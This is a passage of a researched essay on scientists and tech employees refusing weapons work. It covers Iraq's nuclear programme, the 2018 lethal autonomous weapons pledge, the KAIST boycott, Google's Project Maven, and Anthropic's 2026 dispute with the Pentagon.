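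Barzan tried again in the summer of 1981, then gave up and sent Shahristani back to Abu Ghraib prison. Shahristani spent about ten years in solitary confinement. The prisoner who brought his food had access to a guard's car, but Shahristani put off escaping because he did not think he could rescue his family. Security agents had moved in with his wife and children after his arrest. He finally drove out through four gates during the Gulf War. Philstar (2003) dates the escape to February 1991, and the Mail & Guardian's *From prisoner to prime minister* (2004) dates it to March. February is more likely, since he recalled air raids on Baghdad and the bombing stopped at the end of that month. He told Fisk, "I never regretted the stand I took."

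### Jafar's agreement

Jafar had a doctorate from Birmingham and had worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, until Saddam invited him home in the mid-1970s. He felt he could not decline. After Shahristani's arrest he wrote to Saddam twice to vouch for his friend. He also put his two sons on a flight to England, where his wife already was. The intelligence service arrested him on 16 January 1980.

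Nobody beat Jafar, though he could hear other prisoners wailing at night. In June Barzan told him the president wanted a nuclear weapon. Jafar said he had no experience in the field but, by his own account, decided to cooperate. Guards moved him to a large house by the Tigris, where he began reading about how the Manhattan Project had made its uranium.

Jafar's own explanation for his work was the Israeli air strike of 7 June 1981, which destroyed a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha and, he said, "destroyed all my scientific hopes and aspirations". He promised himself that he would help create a new programme, and he thought Iraq should never have given up nuclear weapons when Israel had them. In September, after some 20 months in detention, he met Saddam and said he would try his best.

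His anger was probably genuine, since several colleagues remembered feeling the same. One compared the Israeli attack on the reactor to having a child murdered. But his anger can't explain why he agreed in June 1980, when the reactor was still standing and he was in a cell. He may have agreed out of fear or hope of release, and the attack then gave him a reason to want the programme to succeed.

Shahristani refused to work on the programme, although the police had treated him far worse than Jafar, who agreed. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, but they show that brutality did not guarantee consent. Jafar was also the man the programme needed more. Officials saw him as the likeliest "Oppenheimer of Iraq", whereas Shahristani, a nuclear chemist, had specialised in subjects with little direct bearing on bombs.

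### How the government kept its staff

Iraq's uranium enrichment office opened in January 1982 with at most several hundred people. By early 1991 the whole nuclear programme had several thousand, according to *Nuclear*, a volume of the report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion.

Most of the scientists worked for a mixture of rewards and fear. In May 1981 Saddam gave cars to the top twenty or so scientists at Tuwaitha. Staff were also exempt from conscription into the war with Iran, which caused about a million casualties on both sides combined. That exemption must have made resigning look dangerous even to those the secret police had never threatened. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who fled in 1994, admitted in a memoir reviewed by Middle East Quarterly that "I had sold out for a Mercedes". Hamza later exaggerated his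 rank in the programme, but he had little reason to invent that confession. He also said fear kept most of his colleagues from trying to escape, according to TribLive's *Weapons plan evil, defector says*.

Shahristani's arrest was a warning to everyone at Tuwaitha. When Jafar asked his superiors to help, they said the ruling party had told them not to interfere with the secret police. A former nuclear physicist recalls in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Saddam and ISIS Killed Iraqi Science* that the government forced him and his colleagues to do work that harmed both Iraq and themselves.

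There is less evidence about travel limits in the 1980s. About 200 Iraqi technicians were training in France in 1981, so the government let some staff go abroad. The Iraq Survey Group describes firm bans on leaving the job or the country, but only after 1991, when the weapons work had ended. One scientist recalled that many people left the atomic energy commission in 1999 because conditions were poor. Saddam then forbade others to leave and raised their salaries, which suggests he did not expect the ban alone to keep them.

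### How far the programme had got by 1991

A uranium bomb needs metal that is rich in uranium-235, a rare and slightly lighter form of the element. Jafar's main method used powerful magnets to bend beams of charged uranium atoms, so that the lighter ones landed in a separate collector. The Americans had used this method in the 1940s and later published much of the technology. A second team, under Mahdi Obeidi, worked on gas centrifuges, which separate the two forms by spinning uranium gas at very high speed.

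The programme's first target was 15 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), by January 1991 the magnetic separators had produced about 1.3 kilograms of uranium enriched to a few per cent, and virtually none fit for a bomb. The Iraq Survey Group mentions only "micrograms", but Albright took part in the inspections and worked from Iraq's declarations and monthly progress reports. The main plant had 8 of its planned 90 separators, and in their best month those 8 produced about 5% of their intended output. Obeidi's team had one centrifuge running on a test stand.

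After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash effort to make a single bomb within six months from reactor fuel under international inspection. The effort was several months behind schedule when American-led bombing stopped it in January 1991. By then, Iraq had spent more than $1 billion on enrichment.

### What fear did to the work

A government can easily check whether scientists turn up, but it is much harder to check whether they are trying, sharing their best ideas, or reporting their progress honestly.

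Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, blames coercion for Iraq's failure. His main example is Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who set scientists against one another and imposed impossible deadlines. In 1987 Kamel asked Obeidi how long it would take to get a first centrifuge running. Obeidi thought it would take two years, but he was afraid to say so and answered one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the costly rotor cracked on its first test.

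This story probably comes from Obeidi, who published a memoir, *The Bomb in My Garden*, in 2004. According to the CIA's review, the book cites no sources, but American nuclear specialists found it largely accurate. Obeidi had reasons to present himself as a victim of Kamel. He also had reasons to make the programme sound impressive, and wrote in *Saddam, the Bomb and Me* (2004) that Iraq could have produced dozens of weapons within a few years.

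Fear also kept bad news from Saddam. In 1985 the leading scientists had promised him a breakthrough by 1990. In April 1987 a nervous Jafar told the atomic energy commission that the scientists would miss the deadline. The commissioners argued for hours and decided not to tell Saddam, according to the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (The Page 99 Test, 2016). Two years later, one of Jafar's machines suddenly produced a few grams of much richer uranium, including a speck enriched to 40%. Hamza called this a trick to quiet critics of the programme. Albright finds that the production records fit Hamza's explanation, because the machine could reach such levels only by making minute amounts, and the team never repeated the result.

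None of this proves that Iraqi scientists held back effort because they objected to the bomb. Kamel threatened to jail anyone who deliberately caused delays, so he evidently suspected some of them. But Braut-Hegghammer reports in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) that he never carried out the threat. She attributes the failures mainly to a weak state. Saddam had created competing agencies that blamed one another for delays, and nobody could check for him what the scientists said. She finds that scientists ran the programme without his interference for most of the time.

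The dates also weaken Hymans's case. Kamel took over Obeidi's team in 1987 and the rest of the programme only in late 1988. By then Jafar's magnets were already far behind schedule, although by his own account he wanted to succeed. Albright attributes their poor performance mostly to technical problems, including unreliable ion sources (the parts that produce the beam), badly made vacuum parts and too few trained people. Iraqi engineers had little experience and had chosen a method that needed a lot of labour.

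The centrifuge team made its best progress under Kamel. He ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help, and from 1988 German engineers supplied designs and advice that Albright considers key to the team's steady advance. Since the work sped up under the worst bully, bullying is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Albright also expected the magnets to work eventually. Hymans disagrees, arguing that by 1991 the staff were too exhausted, cynical and divided to use their equipment well.

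A broader comparison supports Hymans's argument. All seven countries that began nuclear weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average, while only three of the ten that began later succeeded, and those took about 17 years. He thinks the later projects did worse mainly because leaders ruled their scientists through greed and fear. But the countries that started later also tended to have less industry and fewer experienced engineers, so the effect of fear is hard to isolate.

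In Iraq, fear probably damaged scientists' honesty more than their effort. Frightened scientists made false promises, wasted a rotor and hid delays from the one man who could have changed the plan. Inexperience and a lack of foreign know-how caused more of the delay than fear did. A covert AI project would be vulnerable to the same dishonesty, because its managers would rely on researchers to tell them which experiments had failed and which were worth a larger run. Researchers might exaggerate results out of fear, or keep good ideas to themselves because they didn't want to help.

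### Kapitsa and the Soviet bomb

Pyotr Kapitsa, one of the Soviet Union's most famous physicists, joined the committee in charge of its atomic bomb in August 1945, under Stalin's secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria. That autumn Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria did not understand the science and showed scientists too little respect. He also argued against copying the American bomb, and asked to leave. Stalin released him in December. The next year the government took away his institute, and he spent years doing experiments in a makeshift laboratory at his country house. He regained the institute only in 1955, after Stalin and Beria were dead. In his 1945 letters Kapitsa complained about how Beria was running the project, though some later admirers credited him with a moral objection to the bomb.

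The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949 without him. Other able physicists had stayed, and Klaus Fuchs and other spies had given them details of the American design. Beria's staff also had good reason to fear him, so fear alone cannot explain why Iraq's programme did so much worse. Hymans, drawing on the historian David Holloway, argues that Soviet physicists kept much of their professional autonomy inside the police-run project. They could decide how to do the physics even under threat, which Kamel would not let Obeidi do.

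## The pledge against autonomous weapons

Iraqi scientists risked prison by refusing weapons work, a danger that AI researchers in democracies seldom face. In July 2018, many of these researchers pledged to refuse work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. No treaty specifically banned such weapons then, and none does now, so the signers were trying to establish a professional norm before there was a law.

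### What the signers promised

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018). Its president, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, announced the pledge on 18 July at a major AI conference in Stockholm. Signers promise not to help develop, make, sell or use lethal autonomous weapons, and not to "support" anyone else's doing so. They also ask governments to pass laws against such weapons.

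More than 160 companies and organisations and about 2,400 people from 90 countries supported the pledge at its launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Supporters included the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, its chief executive Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, and the prominent AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. By August 2026 the institute's page showed 5,218 signatures. Anyone can sign by typing a name into a form that does not ask for a job or employer, so the total does little to show how many signers could build a weapon. The organisers of the 1985 missile-defence pledge, by contrast, could report what share of the leading physics departments had signed.

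It was also easier to tell whether someone had kept the missile-defence pledge, because a signer either took money from the programme or did not. The 2018 pledge concerns a type of weapon, which it describes as "selecting and engaging targets without human intervention", but it doesn't define how much intervention is enough. An operator might approve every target, or might order a group of drones to destroy all the tanks in a valley and leave the software to find them. A human gives the order in both cases, but in the second the software chooses what to attack. Conn's launch statement narrows the meaning somewhat by excluding drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signer could therefore write software that tracks incoming drones, even if someone else could later adapt it to hunt people.

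"Support" is even vaguer. It could mean writing targeting code, selling a general-purpose AI model to an army, or just staying at a company that sells one. The pledge has no penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. Signers who take weapons work risk only their reputations, and only if their colleagues find out and agree that the work breaks the pledge.

### The boycott of KAIST

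A few months before the pledge, some of the same researchers had tried more forceful action against a military AI centre at KAIST, a leading South Korean research university. KAIST opened the centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems on 20 February 2018. According to local news reports cited by Fortune (2018), the centre would produce software for missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

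Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote to KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, to ask about the centre. So did the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. As far as Russell knew, neither got a reply. Russell told Hsu in *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* that Walsh waited two weeks and then proposed a boycott.

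More than 50 researchers from 30 countries signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), including Russell, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI. They said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving it until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

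The organisers planned to release the letter on 4 April. When a reporter asked KAIST about it, the university denied that it intended to build such weapons. Walsh at first thought the reply left "some questions unanswered", according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*. But by 9 April the signers had accepted Shin's public assurances and dropped the boycott, as Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018) reports. Shin, who had apparently ignored private letters for weeks, answered the public threat within days.

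The boycott had advantages that the pledge lacks. It named one university and made one demand, so everyone could see whether Shin had responded. It also threatened the visits and joint projects with foreign colleagues that a research university like KAIST depends on. An arms company needs these much less, which may be why the researchers put pressure on KAIST and not on Hanwha.

It also helped that Shin could satisfy the researchers without closing the centre or cancelling the contract. Russell said that the outcome was the best they could have hoped for short of KAIST repudiating the contract, and that many signers wanted to keep an eye on the centre's work. Shin's promise was also about as imprecise as the later pledge. KAIST could have kept the promise and still built an armed submarine, as long as a person had some meaningful part in firing the weapons.

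The boycott could hardly have left the centre without staff. KAIST had 60 professors working on AI, and the published letter lists no signer from a South Korean institution. The researchers were threatening KAIST's standing abroad, and they knew about the centre only because a newspaper had reported its opening. A covert AI project would try to avoid such publicity. If it were exposed, a boycott might still frighten a university or company that was lending it staff.

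### Google's signers and the Pentagon

The signers at Google have since had to decide what counts as "support". DeepMind's co-founders and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed in 2018. In February 2025 Google dropped its own promise not to use AI for weapons, and Hassabis, one of the co-founders, co-wrote the accompanying blog post (Fortune, 2025). In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose" on classified work. According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the contract advises against autonomous weapons without human oversight but does not forbid them.

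Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, resigned over the deal. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) argues that the signers who stayed are breaking their pledge. They are improving an AI system for a customer that wants autonomous weapons, and their employer has given up its power to restrict how that customer uses the system. Turner thinks they should explain publicly how staying fits the pledge, admit that they no longer hold to it, or leave.

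Google could argue that not prohibiting a use is different from supporting it. Google also says that nobody should use AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). Turner replies that a company can't escape responsibility by arranging not to know what its customer does. That is a reasonable reading of the pledge, but its wording doesn't settle the matter. The organisers wrote it before companies were selling general-purpose models that could both summarise reports and help to pick targets.

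Before resigning, Turner spent months asking well-known signers to use their influence. In February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing the AI company Anthropic to drop its contractual limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, Turner asked Bengio and Russell at a conference in Paris to support Anthropic publicly. Bengio's office declined. Russell agreed to try and told the audience that the Pentagon was running an "extortion racket", but by Turner's account he issued no statement afterwards. Neither man broke the pledge, which commits signers not to help with the weapons but does not require them to campaign against every contract. But Turner found few signers willing to speak up, which leaves the pledge weak as a professional norm.

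Dean signed a court brief in support of Anthropic in March, and stayed at Google when it made its own deal the next month. In August he left after 27 years to found Discovery Loop, a start-up that automates scientific and engineering experiments (Ramesh, 2026, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean leaves after 27 years*). Turner credits Dean with honouring the pledge, but acknowledges that no public information connects his departure with the Pentagon. Google will also invest in the new company (MediaPost, 2026, *DeepMind Chief Scientist Leaves To Start A Company Google Will Invest In*), which suggests a friendly parting more than a protest.

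### The drone-swarm contest

Meyer (2018) noted in *Top AI Researchers—Including Elon Musk—Pledge to Never, Ever Help Anyone* that Musk had signed the pledge and sat on the board of the institute that organised it. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that would turn a commander's spoken or written orders into instructions for fleets of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Musk's company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary, xAI, both entered, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026).

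Whether this work breaks the pledge depends on who chooses the targets. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), one of the officers in charge called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. If an operator picks each target and the software only passes on the order, the drones are not autonomous weapons in the pledge's sense. But The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the later phases of the contest include finding targets and eventually attacking them. SpaceX and xAI were reportedly working on the whole project, while OpenAI limited its part to functions such as voice control and ruled out target selection.

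The pledge would clearly cover software that finds and attacks targets unless a person approved each attack, and the Pentagon's public description does not specify that anyone would. Even with such approval, the developers would have built most of what an autonomous weapon needs, and a later user might only have to remove the approval step. Musk signed as an individual, so his companies made no promise, but it is hard to see how he could avoid supporting a weapon that companies under his control were developing.

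Google also entered the contest, and the Pentagon accepted its proposal, among others, but Google withdrew on 11 February. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. The official explanation was a lack of "resourcing", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. If the review was the reason, this is the clearest case of a company with prominent signers turning down such work on principle, though no public evidence shows that the pledge influenced the decision.

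The Pentagon still had plenty of other candidates after Google withdrew, since xAI, OpenAI and the data-analysis company Palantir had also advanced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic had submitted a proposal even while it was arguing with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons. Google gave a bland reason for leaving, much as Rotblat had to at Los Alamos, so its decision could not encourage other companies to follow until reporters uncovered it eleven weeks later.

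### Whether weapons makers lacked staff

The market for military drones and the software that flies them has grown quickly. In June 2026 the US Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build its first "drone wingmen", uncrewed aircraft meant to accompany piloted ones. Six other companies are competing to write the software that will let the aircraft fly themselves (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*). In September the Pentagon said it would buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of another competition (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). Many small attack drones still have a human pilot, so autonomous weapons have grown less than these orders suggest. But the companies that win the orders gain money and experience that they could use to build such weapons.

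Drone developers have recruited engineers from the same technology companies that employ some of the signers. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* reports that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, has backed several drone ventures that recruited from Google, Apple and SpaceX. Their best-known product, Merops, shoots down other drones, which the pledge would allow. Its maker has also been developing drones that destroy themselves in an attack.

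Drone makers seem to have had more trouble finding parts than willing people. In a 2026 Pentagon competition for $300 million in contracts, most of the start-ups failed to build a drone without Chinese components, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*.

No weapons project is known to have gone short of staff because of the pledge. Some signers have probably turned down recruiters without telling anyone, and nobody has tried to count them. But an employer they turned down could hire someone else, because thousands of engineers who never signed can write drone software. A covert frontier AI project would have fewer people to choose from. If its talent pool is as small as Scher thinks, 5,000 firm refusals from within it could be a serious loss. The 2018 list doesn't guarantee such refusals, since its signers may work in any field and some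 have interpreted their promise loosely.

### The United Nations talks

The organisers also wanted the pledge to encourage governments to agree on a treaty. Talks were already under way through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, an agreement that restricts particular arms such as blinding lasers. By the pledge's launch, 26 countries had endorsed some kind of ban on autonomous weapons, and the institute's page now gives the number as 30. Campaigners and diplomats had been pressing for a ban for years, so the pledge can't account for much of the increase. An endorsement also commits a government to little. China was among the 26 and was also developing military AI that could lead to such weapons.

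Before the convention's conference in Geneva in November 2026, Brazil and six other countries proposed negotiating rules for these weapons. The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Governments did not commit to binding rules, although most supported work towards a treaty. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement". Tegmark complained that states had settled for talking about the problem for a fourteenth year.

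The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening this one. The organisers of the 2018 pledge need to persuade the governments that are buying the weapons. That is harder than the task of the scientists who opposed missile defence in the 1980s, who needed to win over only enough members of Congress to cut a budget. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* points out that the United States promised in its 2025 National Security Strategy to dominate the field.

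*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a Stop Killer Robots briefing written before the Geneva conference, says that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine. ABC News reports that such use is still limited to a few instances. Governments might therefore still agree on rules before the weapons become common, and the pledge gives diplomats who want those rules a list of experts who agree with them. There is no sign so far that the pledge has changed the position of any government opposed to a binding treaty.

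## AI companies and the Pentagon: from Project Maven to Anthropic's refusal

In 2018, the year of the autonomous-weapons pledge, about 4,000 Google employees asked the company to give up a military contract, and Google let it expire. In 2026 Anthropic itself refused to lift two limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, going further than its rivals. The Pentagon found other suppliers in both cases.

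### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a history of the project, gives the example of five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, 2026). Maven's software was supposed to pick out people, vehicles and other objects in the footage. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project, also wanted a "Google Earth for war", a digital map where an officer could click on a dot to get a target's coordinates.

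Cukor wanted Google's best researchers. He tried DeepMind, which did not reply, and then Google Brain, another Google research group, which showed little interest. Google Cloud was looking for customers and took the work, according to Manson's interview in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. It joined in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, a Virginia company. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google used this arrangement to conceal its part in the project, and that executives played down the contract as worth $9 million while expecting it to grow to $250 million a year.

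Word of the contract spread inside Google in late February 2018, and the press reported it in March. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against military work. About a dozen resigned, according to Gizmodo (2018). Some of them thought humans, not algorithms, should do work that could get people killed. Others were also angry about Google's politics, or felt that executives had stopped listening. More than 700 academics signed their own letter. Google answered that its software only flagged images for a person to review, and that the code was open-source, so the military could use it whether or not Google helped.

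On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Google then published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". That October it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying the contract would be inconsistent with those principles, according to *Google drops out of bidding for massive Pentagon cloud contract* (2018).

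The protesters' power came from publicity and from the number of colleagues who agreed with them, since a dozen resignations cannot have left Google short of engineers. Google gave up a good deal of expected income to end the dispute, but it did not give up military work. Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, said in 2019 that the company had made a decision about "a discrete contract" and was still working with the military on many other things.

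Walker was speaking alongside Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, Maven's director, who gave a rare description of a professional norm in practice. He said some of Google's engineers on Maven came to feel "a little bit ostracized" because others criticised them for working with the Pentagon. But they kept working, and FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven* quotes Shanahan as saying that Maven got products it was "very pleased with". The engineers faced this criticism only because their colleagues knew what they were working on.

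### The firms that replaced Google

Current and former Pentagon officials feared that Google's withdrawal could have disastrous effects, according to Tadjdeh's *Google Versus The Pentagon*. The effects were modest, partly because another company maintained Google's algorithms for Maven after the contract ended. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

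Microsoft began related work in 2019 and Amazon in 2020. Data Center Dynamics puts Microsoft's contract at $30 million and Amazon's at $20 million. Both were subcontracts under ECS Federal, the firm that had hired Google, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft, Amazon Win Project Maven Contracts*.

Cukor turned to Palantir for the map, having used its software in Afghanistan. Palantir was reluctant at first because it wanted to analyse the data as well as display it. It built a pilot version within six months, in competition with other firms. This became the Maven Smart System, which every American combatant command now uses and which helped US forces choose targets in Iran in 2026.

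One member of the Maven team wrote that ten civilians killed by an American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 would have lived if the effort to put AI on drone video "had not been delayed", and he blamed Google's resistance for the delay. But the strike came more than two years after Google's contract ended, and several other firms had joined by then. Maven also had many problems unrelated to the protest. Special forces in Somalia found its first software useless and disconnected it, and even after improvements, more than half of its detections were wrong. Its use still grew to over 60 sites in 2018, the year of the revolt. Google's exit probably delayed Maven's map by some months, because Palantir had to start it afresh, and delayed the algorithms by less.

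The Pentagon and Google also learned from the protest how to avoid another one. Shanahan said the lesson was to be more open, but Maven became exempt from freedom-of-information requests soon after the controversy, and its budget is classified. Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, according to a former employee who resigned over Maven. Many technology companies told staff who disliked government work that they could move to another part of the business. This respects people's consciences, but it also lets a company staff a military project with those who don't mind and keep the objectors working on other projects.

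People who don't object to such work may be a worrying group. Kraus recounts that one applicant, asked why they wanted to work on Maven, answered, "I want to reduce the non-American population." The early team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered the applicant a job.

### Google drops its promise

Google's 2018 principles listed work it would refuse whatever the benefits, but on 4 February 2025 it removed the bans on weapons and surveillance. Google now appears to ask whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms, a test it can apply separately to each contract.

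Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google in 2023, criticised the reversal, but no revolt like that of 2018 followed. Manson says protests against taking AI to war had mostly gone away by then. Staff complained more openly in 2026, once the change had consequences. Hassabis, who had co-written the announcement, maintained that the principles "haven't changed". Turner pointed out the contradiction in a staff discussion channel on his last day at DeepMind. He recalls in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that many colleagues said they were disappointed.

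### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. It signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and it loosened its usual terms for national-security customers. But it still prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for "mass surveillance of Americans".

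In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th. These dates come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, court-released emails between Amodei and a Pentagon undersecretary indicate that the two sides were fighting over limits on how the military could use Claude, not over its access to Claude.

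President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a "supply chain risk", which lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Hegseth had at first claimed that military contractors must stop using Claude even in unrelated business. This would have affected many of Anthropic's largest customers, and Turner thinks the claim scared some of them even though Hegseth later backed down.

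Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws, and the courts have disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had acted illegally. She found that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its ‘arrogance’" and could give no reason to think the company would sabotage its own model (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). Her order left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

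On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform tasks the contract allowed, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On this reasoning, a company that has publicly refused one use of its product may be a security risk because it might secretly prevent another use.

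Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote that the court would probably agree because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No decision had been reported by early December. For now, the Pentagon can continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

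The military was slow to replace Claude after denouncing Anthropic. In late March, weeks after the label, Manson reported that American forces were using Claude to speed up their targeting decisions in the war against Iran. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). This shows that a supplier's refusal can take months to have any practical effect once its product is in use. Claude's use in Iran doesn't show that anybody ignored Anthropic's limits, because the company had never objected to most of this work.

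### The rivals and their employees

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. More than 500 employees of OpenAI and Google had just signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their chief executives to stand with Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. Some OpenAI staff protested the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and at least one senior employee resigned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said he would renegotiate parts of it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed to similar terms.

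Google took two months longer, and its employees used the time to press for limits. Turner decided that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, because a few hard-to-replace people drive most AI teams. So he concentrated on Dean, by then Google's chief scientist, and collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking him to fight for limits. He also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, who never told him what they thought of it. There is no public sign that Dean threatened to leave if Google signed.

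The Pentagon was hesitating too. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven in 2018. The court brief that Dean and other Google researchers had signed in support of Anthropic added to their worry that Google might back out again. The 2018 protest may therefore have delayed the deal a little. But a government wary of employee protests can also buy from companies whose staff are less likely to object.

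Google signed its Pentagon deal on 27 April, the same day more than 600 employees sent its chief executive a letter opposing it. They wanted Google to refuse all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (quoted in TechYes, 2026). Senior managers had repeatedly told staff that Google would not give in, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The Decoder reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own.

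The letter eventually had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the 2018 total, and Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. In May, DeepMind employees in Britain voted to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*), but the contract remained in place.

### Employees and employers compared

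Employees and their employer can refuse the same work, but they have different kinds of power. A single engineer controls only their own labour, which a large company can usually replace, so most of the pressure in 2018 and 2026 came from embarrassing the company in public. Turner tried instead to use the scarcity of star employees, but nobody knows whether his plan would have worked, because it needed one who would threaten to leave.

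Because Anthropic controlled the model and the contract, its leaders withheld the whole company's work with one decision and did not have to persuade thousands of people to act together. The company could also afford the dispute. In August, with the label still in force, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it did so in November. But a few executives can reverse such a decision as easily as they made it. Google's leaders withdrew their promise on weapons after less than seven years, leaving any employees who still believed in it to object on their own.

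Layoffs have weakened employees' leverage since 2018. The former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that cost-cutting has made it harder to organise, and that companies think AI may replace their engineers. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the Pentagon deal or the letter against it, because Google never clearly announced that it was negotiating. The few researchers whom every rival would like to hire have less reason to fear dismissal, but most have not used that freedom.

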